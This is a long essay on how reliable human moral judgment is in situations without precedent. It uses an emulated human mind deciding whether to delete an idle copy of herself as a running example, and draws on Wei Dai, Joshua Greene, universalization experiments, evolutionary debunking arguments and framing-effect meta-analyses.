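# The reliability of human moral judgment in situations without precedent

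## Copying a human mind and the choices it would then face

People form their moral judgments within a fairly narrow kind of life, with one body, one stream of memory, some eighty years, and dealings with others of roughly equal power. The question is how reliable those judgments are outside that life, in situations without precedent, meaning choices of a kind that no human or human culture has made and seen the results of. Philosophers have long invented such cases as thought experiments. The cases now matter in practice for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because one proposal for safe advanced AI is to copy a whole human brain into software. The copy would have human values without anyone having to write them down. A powerful copy would also face choices that so far exist only in thought experiments.

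### Scan, model, run

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The resulting mind is called an emulated person. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

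So an emulation's advantage over an imitation lies in new situations, where the imitation breaks down. The emulation does whatever the person would have done there, which may or may not be good.

To emulate a brain, researchers first record its activity while it is alive. They then preserve it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. This process destroys the original brain. Software traces the nerve fibres through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To turn the map into a working model, modellers give each neuron an equation. In the simplest version, the neuron adds up incoming current, fires when the total passes a threshold, and resets. Finally, they run the network, ideally with a real or virtual body that supplies sensations and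 carries out movements.

A map of a brain's connections omits the strength of the signal at each contact between neurons, how learning changes the contact, and the effect of chemicals that spread through the whole system, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one start up a brain from the map of its connections?") in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Modellers have to guess these or fit them to data.

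The fruit fly is about as far as anyone has got in copying a brain. Researchers completed a map of an adult female's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper, and the company had not released the new part, which links the brain to the body. Every neuron in that model has the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. More fly demonstrations followed in September, and Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The title refers to a demonstration in which a fly brain seems to play a rhythm game. Its maker had told people that it was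 overtrained on a single track and did not carry over to others.

Nobody has emulated a human brain or a mouse brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the necessary resolution is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. A whole brain has 86 billion neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the goal as "likely a few decades away". A 2026 assessment, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, identifies one obstacle that could affect a copy's character. Connections between neurons change over hours and days, and scientists poorly understand the rules that govern those changes. A copy with slightly wrong rules would probably still be coherent, but its emotions and personality would drift away from the original's. It would still be recognisable,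 much as a person might be after years of medication.

That would be an engineering failure, and engineers may one day fix it. The moral question starts with a copy that works.

### Copying values instead of stating them

Anyone who wants to program a machine to pursue human values must first specify those values, and people cannot fully describe even their own. They can recognise a betrayal or an unfair share without having a rule that identifies every case. A copied brain would contain whatever allows people to make these judgments.

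A 2025 post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, argues that a more intelligent agent could be aligned with a less intelligent one, meaning that its aims would match those of the person it serves. Many people doubt this, and the post offers uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, as an example of how it could happen. If a person's brain were scanned and the copy run faster, the copy would be more capable than the original but would remember the same life, love the same family and worry about the same dangers. In the discussion below the post, its author suggests that there is no shorter route to alignment, because human values may be about as complex as the mind that holds them. One would then have to run the mind to find out exactly what it values.

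The post's central claim, called "weak upload sufficiency", is that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. If so, an emulated person with a comfortable virtual home and secure hardware who became the most powerful agent in the world would protect her original and try to improve the original's life. She would not take the original apart for raw materials. A stronger version of the claim is that near-perfect alignment is possible, even with the original's wishes from before the copying. The author believes this of some people but not others, and suspects that the alignment decays with time because a copy left to itself drifts away from the original mind.

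*Alignment as uploading with more steps* adds a caveat to the weak claim: running the upload 10,000 times faster than everything else "until it goes insane" could break the tie between copy and original. At that speed, a single day outside is 27 years inside, with nobody else to talk to. The paper sets the case aside, arguing that basically competent schemes would avoid it, and offers no further defence because the author has never seen a solid argument to the contrary. This dismisses the case a little too quickly, since nobody has any experience of a human mind under such conditions. Nobody knows how fast the upload would have to run before the trouble started, or whether the emulated person would notice it.

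Even if weak upload sufficiency is true, it only concerns loyalty to one human being. We can't tell from a mother's loyalty to her son how she would divide a galaxy, and an emulated person could faithfully protect her original while making a ruinous choice about everything else. One commenter raised this problem, fearing people "doing actively terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies". The author replied that an emulation society would need good governance and careful selection of the first people to be copied. The author called this a serious challenge but somewhat separate from alignment, though it is the main challenge where moral judgment is concerned.

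### Three choices, and the powers behind them

An emulated person is software, so one choice she would face is whether to edit her own motives. She might turn down her boredom, remove an old grief, or make herself fonder of strangers. She would have to make this decision using the same motives she would be replacing. People already work on their motives with drugs, therapy and religious vows, but the work is slow and partial, and no one keeps a saved copy of the earlier self in case the change proves a mistake.

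An emulated person could also create other minds. With enough computers, she could start a thousand copies of herself, or design new kinds of minds and decide in advance what they would enjoy and how long they would last. Parents, by contrast, have children one at a time and do not choose their characters. Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist, has been an academic subject that people have rarely had to apply, but she would face its questions daily.

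The last example is dividing the resources of many galaxies. Wills, treaties and budgets all divide scarce resources, and the people who draw them up know roughly what the shares are for. Giving everyone now alive everything they have ever wanted would take only a tiny fraction of the resources of many galaxies, and no government has had to decide what the rest should be for.

An emulated person could escape constraints that have applied to rulers and inventors even when they did things no one had done before. A ruler needs generals and tax collectors, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. An inventor releases a machine into a world that has years to react to it. Both also grow old. If an emulated person ran at 10,000 times human speed, a protest that took a week to reach her would arrive after nearly two centuries of her own life. She could also staff a whole administration with copies of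 herself, so she would not need other people's consent. If a thousand copies approved a plan, their agreement should count as one person's approval, because they would all share any blind spot in her judgment. Editing her mind could also remove the human fears and attachments that even tyrants have had and that their subjects could count on.

Emulated people would not have these powers at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one emulated person at normal human speed would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of the brain's connections in memory. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per person, a middle figure, that entire stock could run only 5,000 people. The estimates are rough, and their author made them with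 a language model's help, but they suggest that early emulated people would be few and slow, with time to consult. How long that would last depends on the price of computing.

### Distributional shift in a person

A program trained to recognise animals in photographs taken by day may label photographs taken at night wrongly, and with complete confidence. Engineers use the term "distributional shift" for a change from the kind of situation in which a system learned to a kind it has not met. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, applied the idea to people. Evolution and upbringing shaped human values, with little foresight, in a limited range of circumstances. Dai saw no reason to expect such values to be any more reliable in new situations than trained software is.

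He worried even about AI systems that sincerely try to help. They might give people power so fast that their moral development could not keep up, leaving them with values that no longer apply or that give "essentially random answers". They might offer pleasures that one part of a person's motivation cannot resist, as some video games already do. Or, in searching for what a person would most approve of, they might find something the person would approve of only because of a flaw in their judgment. Machine-learning researchers know this last problem well and call such inputs adversarial examples.

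One researcher who replied to Dai granted that people behave badly in some situations, and asked what the comparison with machines added to that. Dai answered that it had changed his estimate of the size of the problem. He had once thought that moral judgment, like software with bugs, failed only in rare cases. He now suspected that human values "make sense" only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and that people would behave badly all around it. A careful person can avoid a few rare faults, but if the region is small, most of what an emulated person could do with a galaxy lies outside it, and care in each separate choice will not bring her back inside.

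Dai offered an analogy between two kinds of learning system and reported no experiment. The analogy may fail in an important way because people, unlike the animal classifier, can notice that a case is strange and reason about it explicitly, though how far such reasoning extends to new cases is disputed. The analogy gives some reason to suspect that human moral judgment becomes unreliable in unfamiliar cases, but it provides no estimate of where that begins.

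Another reader thought the claim might not make sense. A classifier that calls a bus an ostrich is wrong because it was meant to match human judgment. But human values are the standard, so the reader asked how they could be misaligned with themselves. The reader also did not consider "random" a fault, since any basic value is arbitrary in the sense that no further reason stands behind it. The reader expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, which is not the same as ranking them at random.

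Dai admitted that he had no formal account, but argued that values can be more or less arbitrary. A value learned in childhood about familiar things, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. The verdict that a mind happens to produce far outside its experience looks more like the value caused by a cosmic ray, and it would be odd to call it the person's real values and then reshape the world to suit it. He conceded part of the point, suggesting that values apply to a person's mental model of the world and that there may be no verdict at all when a situation is too alien to model. Philosophical reasoning might still find a right way to extend values from situations where they do make sense.

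### Four things "reliable" can mean

The two of them were partly arguing about different things, because a value system can be unreliable in several ways and the objection applies more strongly to some than to others. An emulated person, for example, might have to decide whether to start a million copies of herself for a day's work and delete them in the evening.

Suppose she approves the plan when she reads in the memo that the copies "end", but refuses when she reads that they "die". Her verdict is unstable because it changes when nothing morally relevant does. A change caused by wording alone is called a framing effect. The objection does not work against this kind of failure, since both verdicts come from her own values and contradict each other, so no outside standard is needed to see that something has gone wrong.

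Or suppose that nothing in her values settles whether deleting a day-old copy is a death or only the loss of a day's memories. A question is *determinate* for her if her values fix an answer, whether or not she knows it, so this question would be indeterminate. Dai's remark about situations too alien to model applies to this case. The reader's talk of indifference does too, although indifference is itself an answer, namely that the options are equally good. Adding a small bonus to one option shows whether she is indifferent or has no answer. If she ranks two plans as exactly equal, then one extra pleasant hour for the copies in the first plan should make her prefer it. If she is as stuck as before, she had never ranked the plans as equal.

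Her values might also be perfectly stable and determinate, yet direct her to turn every star within reach into copies of a single contented afternoon. An answer is *sane* if the person, and most people, would not regard it as monstrous or absurd on informed reflection. Dai's cosmic ray example is about sanity in this sense. An objector can fairly say that other people's horror only reflects a conflict between their values and hers. That objection is weaker if she would be horrified herself once she understood what she had ordered.

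The remaining term, *correct*, means that the verdict matches a moral truth that doesn't depend on what she or anyone else values. Philosophers who believe such truths exist are called moral realists, and those who deny it are called anti-realists.

A realist can ask for all four, and will care most about the last. Realists treat instability as a sign of error, because if the two verdicts about the million copies conflict, at least one is false. Sanity doesn't guarantee truth, since people can be horrified by a right answer and untroubled by a wrong one. Where a person's values leave a question open, the moral facts may still settle it, though she may have no way to find out what they are.

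An anti-realist can ask for the first three and replace the fourth with idealised values, meaning what a person would value after learning more and reflecting longer under good conditions. Her present verdict can be mistaken by that standard, so Dai's worry remains even if there are no moral facts. But idealised values provide a single standard only if her reflection would settle on one set of values, which is far from certain.

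An intermediate position came up in the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Perhaps there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn one person's emotions, drives and half-formed intuitions into consistent preferences. An emulated person could then get her own values wrong, and might never find out if she lacked the philosophical skill or the inclination. The post's author does not believe in "correct" values, and gives this as one reason for not worrying much about wasted cosmic resources. A commenter replied that if nothing is correct even relative to a single person, the situation is more troubling than the author seems to think. The commenter's argument is stronger, because the author concedes that even one individual's values may not settle into a unique equilibrium, and where they do not, a perfect copy of the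 brain would not settle into one either.

Some of the evidence does not depend on whether moral realism is true. A psychologist can test the stability of people's judgments by presenting the same case in two wordings, and neither realists nor anti-realists have grounds to dismiss the result. The sanity of those judgments is harder to test, because the only available check on a human answer about galaxies is more human reflection on the same question.

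## How people reach a moral verdict on a new kind of case

Suppose an emulated person starts a copy of herself in March to sort through an archive. The copy finishes the job in June and she pauses it. It feels nothing in storage, but it has three months of memories that she does not share. Storage costs money, and she wonders whether she may delete the copy. The question has no precedent, but she would have an answer, probably within a second or two.

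She could get her answer in several ways. She might just feel that deleting the copy is wrong, or she might work out what would follow from deleting it. She might compare the copy with something she has already made up her mind about, or ask what would happen if everyone did the same. People use all of these methods in ordinary life and mix them freely. How far she can trust each one in a new case depends on where its information comes from.

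### Learned feelings and planned outcomes

An intuition is a moral verdict that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. According to dual-process theories of moral judgment, intuitions come from fast, automatic processes, many of them emotional, while explicit reasoning comes from slower, more effortful ones. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene compares the two kinds of process to a camera's automatic settings and manual mode. He also restates the distinction in terms of two kinds of learning from computer science, an idea he credits to Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, who each proposed it in 2013.

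A model-free learner attaches a good or bad feeling directly to an action, based on how the action has turned out before. A rat that finds cheese after turning right out of a red room will feel an urge to turn right the next time it is there. The red room then comes to feel good in itself, so the rat also learns the turn that leads there from a blue room. It can learn a whole maze this way without any idea of where it is going. A model-based learner explores the maze, builds a map and uses it to plan a route. If someone blocks the usual passage, a rat with a map takes another route, while a rat without one may have to start again, with its old habits getting in the way.

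Greene quotes Cushman's account of an experiment that separates valuing an action from valuing its outcome. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They take the rat away from the lever, feed it until it loses interest in food, and then return it. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, although it no longer wants the food, because its training attached value to the pressing itself.

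Greene thinks people can override many of their moral feelings but can't make them go away. For example, most people find the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge horrible, even when his body would stop a runaway trolley and save five lives.

An emulated person would bring at least two feelings of this kind to the idle copy. She is at ease deleting files, because she has deleted thousands and nothing bad came of it, and she has a strong aversion to harming someone who is asleep. She will probably feel the ease if the storage system lists the copy as a file name and a size, and the aversion if it displays her own face with the eyes closed. She acquired both feelings before any copies existed, so the strength of either is a poor guide to whether it fits this case.

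Planning is more flexible. She can reason that the copy will not suffer, that three months of memories will disappear, that someone else can use the storage, and that other copies who hear about it may refuse to let her pause them. This takes effort, and Greene points out that every step is another chance to make a mistake.

Planning also needs values to start from, because predicting where each action leads does not determine which outcome is better. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot taste. Planning with a map would not save the rat, because the map marks the food as good. Similarly, the emulated person can predict exactly which memories will vanish and still not know how bad it is for someone to lose three months of memories while the rest of her lives on. To judge that, she has to go back to her feelings or to a principle she accepts on other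 grounds.

### Comparing the case with settled ones

She might look for a principle in cases she has already settled. Doctors may not kill a patient in a dreamless coma who will wake up in a month, even if they need the bed, which suggests she must keep the copy. But patients also accept sedatives that leave them with no memory of an afternoon, and nobody thinks someone dies when the afternoon is lost. This suggests she may delete the copy if doing so erases only a stretch of memory.

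In his lecture notes *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill observes that a bizarre case can have familiar parts. Few people have stood on a footbridge above a runaway trolley, but most have experienced betrayal, felt used, or had no good option, so perhaps nothing in the footbridge case is new. Butterfill thinks that to be confident of this, one would have to identify all the key components, show that each is familiar, and show that combining them adds nothing unfamiliar.

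The idle copy seems to fail the last of these tests. Its case is new because one stream of experience would end for good while someone with nearly the same mind carries on. The coma patient has no second self, and the sedated patient wakes up in the same body, having lost an afternoon. Each comparison captures the half of the case that the other leaves out, and she has no third settled case she could use to weigh them.

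### Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it

People also make up new rules, and experiments provide good evidence of one way they do it. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied the question "What if everybody did that?" They focused mainly on what they call threshold problems, in which an action harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. For example, one angler with a powerful new hook can catch more fish at no one's expense, but the fishery collapses if enough anglers use the hook.

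Taken literally, the question gives silly results. It would be wrong to become a dentist, because a society of nothing but dentists would fall apart. Levine and colleagues suggest that people really ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and most people don't want to. So the number that matters is the number of "interested parties", the people who would do the thing if they saw nothing wrong with it. If U(n) is the total benefit when n people act, and nᵢ is the number of interested parties, their model of the probability that someone judges the action acceptable is

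P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

The model compares a world in which nobody acts with one in which everyone who wants to act does. The parameter τ sets how strongly that difference affects the verdict, and β sets which way people lean when the two worlds are about equally good. In an invented example, τ is 1 and β is 0. If two anglers want to use the hook and the town would be 2 units better off if both did, the probability that a person judges using it acceptable is about 88 per cent. If ten want to use it and the town would be 2 units worse off if all of them did, the probability is about 12 per cent.

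In their first study, Levine and colleagues described various wrongs to participants and offered four explanations of why each was wrong. Participants could accept any number of them. For threshold problems such as overfishing, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77 per cent of responses. They accepted that the act had harmed someone in only 20 per cent, that it was unfair in 32 per cent, and that the person could have helped more people in 9 per cent.

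This result is weaker than it looks, because participants also accepted the "everyone" explanation in 52 per cent of responses about plain harms such as hitting a person, where it is hardly a natural explanation. Participants could also find an explanation convincing when they saw it in a list without having used it to reach their verdict.

In a better test, Levine and colleagues asked participants about a lakeside town where twenty holidaymakers fish sustainably until a new hook becomes available. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three of them use it, but if more than seven do, the fish are certain to be gone by the end of the summer. Participants judged whether John, who wants to use the hook, may do so. The study varied how many of the others were interested but made clear that they would not use it, so John's fishing does no damage in any version. Someone who judges by actual consequences,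 or by an existing rule, should therefore give the same verdict however many neighbours are tempted. Levine and colleagues conclude that participants' verdicts rule out both of these explanations, as well as a third, that participants feared the others would use the hook after all. A further experiment counted against the idea that people just follow the prevailing norm, and another found evidence of the same reasoning in children.

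These experiments give some reason to hope that human judgment can cope with new cases, since people had no rule about the hook and could generate one. But the novelty was modest, because everyone knows about fish, neighbours and greed, and the experimenters told participants exactly where the danger began. Levine and colleagues do not claim that people mainly make moral judgments this way, and according to MIT News it remains unclear how often they do. The later paper *How do People Universalize?* describes how complex the task is even for a queue. To imagine a world in which nobody respects queues, one has to imagine each person planning around what all the others will do, while the others do the same.

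Asking what would happen if everyone did the same will help the emulated person less than it helped the angler. If deleting a copy wrongs the copy, the first deletion is already wrong, just as the first robbery is, and she does not need to imagine everyone doing it. If it does not wrong the copy, she may have a real threshold problem. One deletion would do no damage, but if everyone felt free to delete idle copies, no copy would agree to a pause and a useful practice would collapse. She therefore has to settle the hard part, whether deletion wrongs the copy, before the question can help her.

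The model also adds no restraint when only one person has the power to act. If only one person can divide up a galaxy, the number of interested parties is one, and the model compares U(0) with U(1), which is the ordinary question of what will happen if she does it. Asking what would happen if everyone did it restrains people because there are others like them, but there might be no one else like a sufficiently powerful emulated person.

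### Greene's "cognitive miracle"

In all of this the emulated person keeps falling back on feelings that she acquired somewhere else. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, has an argument about when people should distrust such feelings. It runs as follows:

1. Fast, automatic responses work well only where trial and error has shaped them.
2. There are three known ways for trial and error to do this. Genes can pass on the experience of ancestors, as with a fear of snakes. Culture can pass on the experience of other people, as with a fear of guns in someone whom no gun has ever hurt. And people learn from what happens to them, as when a child touches a hot stove.
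3. An unfamiliar problem is one with which people have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience.
4. It would therefore be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good moral instincts about unfamiliar problems.

Greene concludes that people facing unfamiliar moral problems should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning. He calls this the No Cognitive Miracles Principle.

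Because an unfamiliar problem is defined as one where our experience is inadequate, it follows almost automatically that good instincts about it would be a miracle. If people turned out to have good instincts about some strange problem, we could always say their experience had been adequate after all. The claims that could turn out false are that there are only three sources of information, and that a particular problem is unfamiliar. According to Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Greene offers two signs of unfamiliarity. Either the problem arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the non-moral facts. The idle copy very clearly shows the first sign.

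Greene then draws a much more ambitious conclusion, that people should lean towards consequentialism when a problem is unfamiliar. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, while deontologists hold that duties and rights can forbid an act even when its results are best. Most people would flip a switch to divert a trolley from five people to one, as a consequentialist would recommend, but most would refuse to push the man off the footbridge, which fits deontology better. The conclusion depends on Greene's argument, based partly on brain scans, that judgments like the refusal to push come from automatic emotion and judgments like the willingness to flip the switch come from conscious reasoning.

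The evidence for this further step is shaky. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, point out that in the usual dilemmas the consequentialist option is also the one that requires acting. The standard method therefore counts someone as a consequentialist even if they would also flip the switch to save one person by killing another. The balance of lives makes no difference to this person's answer, and they may just prefer to act. The brain scan evidence has problems too. According to Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, Greene's own lists place one brain region, the inferior parietal lobe, in both the emotional and the reasoning systems.

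Conscious reasoning also does not have to end in consequentialism. Lott cites the philosopher Warren Quinn, who defended a traditional limit on using people as means by appealing to an ideal of community in which each person is treated, as far as possible, as existing only for purposes that he or she can share. An emulated person could reason this way about the idle copy. The copy agreed to sort the archive, and she could ask whether it would also have agreed to end when the work was done. She would be reasoning consciously about consent rather than the total of good results. Greene's further step fails, but the No Cognitive Miracles Principle does not depend on it, and only the principle matters for unprecedented cases.

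Lott also doubts that the psychology makes any difference. He argues that an intuition's psychological origin doesn't undermine good reasons for it, and that an intuition no one can give good reasons for was already doubtful. I think he is right that the psychology cannot settle whether she may delete the copy, but she can use it to decide which of her intuitions to seek reasons for. That is useful to someone who has thousands of intuitions and no time to examine them all.

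### Can anyone tell which problems are unfamiliar?

Dale mainly thinks Greene should give up the word "unfamiliar". If a problem is unfamiliar only when people have no ready-made responses to it at all, then nothing is unfamiliar, since even a first driving lesson draws on eyesight, hand movements and years of sitting in cars. Counting any new element as enough would make almost every problem unfamiliar, because no two decisions are exactly alike. Dale looks for a threshold in between, such as a certain amount of effortful thought, but finds no principled place to put it. Familiarity also varies between people, so climate change may be a new problem for the species but an old one for the daughter of two climate scientists.

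Dale shows convincingly that there is no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar problems, but Greene doesn't need one. He could say that the less relevant experience people have had, the less they should trust their instincts. Dale's argument from diversity also depends on his choice of examples. He counts people as somewhat familiar with terrorism or global poverty because they have thought about it and discussed it. But Greene's argument was about trial and error, and discussing a problem is not the same as trying a solution and seeing the result. In the case of the idle copy, the differences in people's experience also mostly disappear, because nobody grew up with the practice of deleting copies.

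Butterfill raises another difficulty in *Cognitive Miracles*, also a lecture note. Whether a problem is unfamiliar depends on how the fast processes work, and we don't know much about how they work in ethics. A problem can look strange without being unfamiliar in this sense. Experts rely on fast processes even for chess positions, which might seem to require slow thought. Someone who has never seen a cartoon can easily follow the movement in one, although humans evolved without cartoons. The fast processes that track moving objects rely on simple principles of motion that are false as physics but also work for drawings. Moral intuition might rest on principles that also work for emulated people.

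Butterfill notes that fast processes in other domains have built-in limits that expertise does not remove, so some situations that look ordinary may turn out to be unfamiliar. An emulated person's home could look like a house, and her paused copy could look like a sister asleep upstairs. The scene would feel familiar, but that feeling would not be evidence that her instincts apply.

Butterfill suggests two ways of applying the principle without knowing how moral intuition works. One comes from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who advises people to trust an intuition when their past experience is representative of the decision at hand and has come with plenty of valid feedback. The idle copy meets neither condition. The other, less reliable way is Greene's proposal to treat disagreement as a warning. Dale objects that people disagree about familiar problems too, and agreement doesn't prove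 that an intuition is safe to trust, especially when the people who agree are copies of one person.

### Intuitions that keep learning

In 2014, the philosopher Peter Railton offered a more hopeful picture of intuition. In Greene's summary, Railton argues that intuitions come from sophisticated learning systems that take in a great deal of experience and adjust to it. His main example is an imaginary defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she senses that she is losing the jury, so she drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling came from years of experience in court, not from reflex or conscious reasoning, and she could not say what she had learned.

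Railton makes a similar point about a story that psychologists use to argue that moral intuition is unintelligent. An adult brother and sister have sex once, with contraception, and all goes well. People condemn them but can't explain why. Railton replies that the pair recklessly risked their relationship. Those who condemn them may have sensed this risk even though they couldn't put it into words.

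Greene accepts almost all of this, but he replies that an intuition can be flexible while a person is forming it and still be rigid when she has to use it. Good intuitions require experience with cases that represent the ones to come, and feedback in line with the values that the learner really holds. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. Railton grants the main point in a passage that Greene quotes, saying that intuitions will be poor if the experience behind them is "impoverished, unrepresentative, or biased".

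So Railton's argument gives an emulated person no reason to trust her first feeling about the idle copy. But it does give her some reason to think that after a subjective century of pausing, restoring and merging copies, her feelings about the practice might become as finely tuned as the lawyer's.

I doubt that this would work for deletion. Unlike a restored copy, a deleted copy can't complain about how she treated it. Each deletion would free up storage and nobody would object, so her unease would probably fade whether or not she was doing something terrible. As with Greene's slow poison, she would have plenty of experience but the wrong feedback. A choice such as dividing up a galaxy may happen only once, so she would not get any practice at it.

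### Whether explicit reasoning does better

Greene advises people to reason more when their instincts have no basis, which helps only if reasoning is more reliable than instinct in such cases. AI safety researchers debated this in the comments on Wei Dai's 2018 post, which compared human values with trained software. One thought the comparison was weaker than it seems. He expected quick value judgments to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside current environments, but he did not think it was obvious that explicit reasoning would be too.

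Dai replied that explicit reasoning might reach correct judgments given enough time and friendly discussion, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. In the short and medium run, he thought, it could often be wrong. He also suggested that reasoning has its own adversarial examples, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

People can check their intuition and reasoning against each other, and Dai considered this a safety mechanism because people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, for example when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, and people can be so confident in one that they override the other. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be examples of people exploiting these weaknesses in others.

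The other researcher agreed on balance, but he pointed out that explicit reasoning has already worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they learned from. Dai's examples don't address this point.

Reasoning has helped a species that evolved in small foraging bands send probes to other planets and eradicate smallpox, but I am less sure how much of that success carries over to ethics. When engineers miscalculate an orbit, the probe misses its planet and they learn of the error. Someone who reasons her way to the wrong conclusion about idle copies may never learn of hers, because she lacks that kind of feedback, which is also why her intuitions would not improve. Long arguments are especially risky without such checks. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance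 that all ten are right is about 60 per cent.

Greene also worries that someone who deliberates for a long time may only be averaging her good and bad intuitions, in which case her verdict will follow the bad ones if they are stronger. More thinking helps if she has some idea of how her intuitions are likely to go wrong.

A person who notices that a case is strange can at least wait. An emulated person who feels confused about the idle copy can keep it in storage for another year, at some cost, and go on thinking. This gives her an advantage over the rat at the lever, but only when waiting is possible and she notices her confusion.

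### When a value's origin counts against it

One way to find out how intuitions go wrong is to ask where they came from. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

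Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped some or all of our values, and that it favours values that help organisms reproduce, whether or not those values are true. They conclude that the values shaped this way are unjustified. Local versions of the argument apply only to some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution discredits egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. Global versions apply to all of morality.

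Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial". Some critics object that the same reasoning would discredit many beliefs nobody wants to give up. Dale and Saad consider the global versions arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to overhaul most of one's beliefs to accept it. A global version would also leave the emulated person with nothing to reason from, since any value she might use to correct her other values would be suspect too.

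The local versions are more useful to her. She might work out that her horror at ending the copy comes from ancestors for whom every death was final and nobody left a second self behind. That would weaken the horror as evidence, but it wouldn't show that deletion is harmless. To treat both feelings fairly, she would have to examine her ease about ending the copy in the same way. If it seems natural to her that her own stream of experience should continue and the copy's should stop, that preference also has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would tell her to distrust it. She may well end up with less confidence in both feelings and no verdict about the copy.

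Moral anti-realists can resist part of this, because they think there is no independent moral truth for evolution to have led people's attitudes away from. Dale and Saad draw a comparison with etiquette, where nobody thinks a custom's history shows it to be mistaken. But an anti-realist who learns where one of her values came from may still find that she no longer wants it, and by the standard of her idealised values, that counts against it.

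An emulated person might be persuaded too easily by a debunking argument. Dale and Saad warn that AI systems could change their values in response to such an argument whether or not its assumptions are correct, and she could do the same. If she can edit her own motives, she could remove her horror the same afternoon she read the argument, and would then lack the feeling that might have made her go back and check it.

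## How much moral verdicts change with wording, order and time

An emulated person judging the idle copy could check whether she would give the same verdict again before she asks whether it is right. Psychologists have tested the consistency of moral verdicts in tens of thousands of people. They reword a case, change the order in which people read several cases, or ask again a week later, and then measure how much the answers change. Their cases involve runaway trolleys and epidemics, so the results apply to her only if the same factors would also change her verdict.

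### One epidemic in two wordings

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The others chose between the same two options described in terms of deaths, where either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. With the first wording, 72 per cent preferred the sure option, compared with 22 per cent with the second.

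McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled the published experiments of this kind, 146 of them with 49,564 participants. In most of these experiments one group read the positive wording and a separate group read the negative one, which psychologists call a between-subjects design. To compare experiments that used different scales, McDonald and colleagues converted each result to a standard measure,

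d = (average answer with one wording − average answer with the other) / s,

where s is the typical spread of answers within a group. The pooled result was d = 0.50.

If the answers in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, d gives the probability that a random answer from the group whose wording favours higher ratings will be higher than a random answer from the other group. This probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.50 it is about 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if wording made no difference. On a yes-or-no question, an effect of this size is roughly the difference between 40 and 60 per cent of people saying yes.

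The true effect is probably smaller. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and McDonald and colleagues found fewer small experiments with weak effects than expected, along with a suspicious cluster of results just at the usual threshold of statistical significance. They applied a standard correction, which added 93 results that seemed to be missing and reduced d to 0.22. At that size, a random answer from one group is higher than a random answer from the other about 56 per cent of the time. The correction depends on a guess about which results went unpublished, so 0.22 is not precise either.

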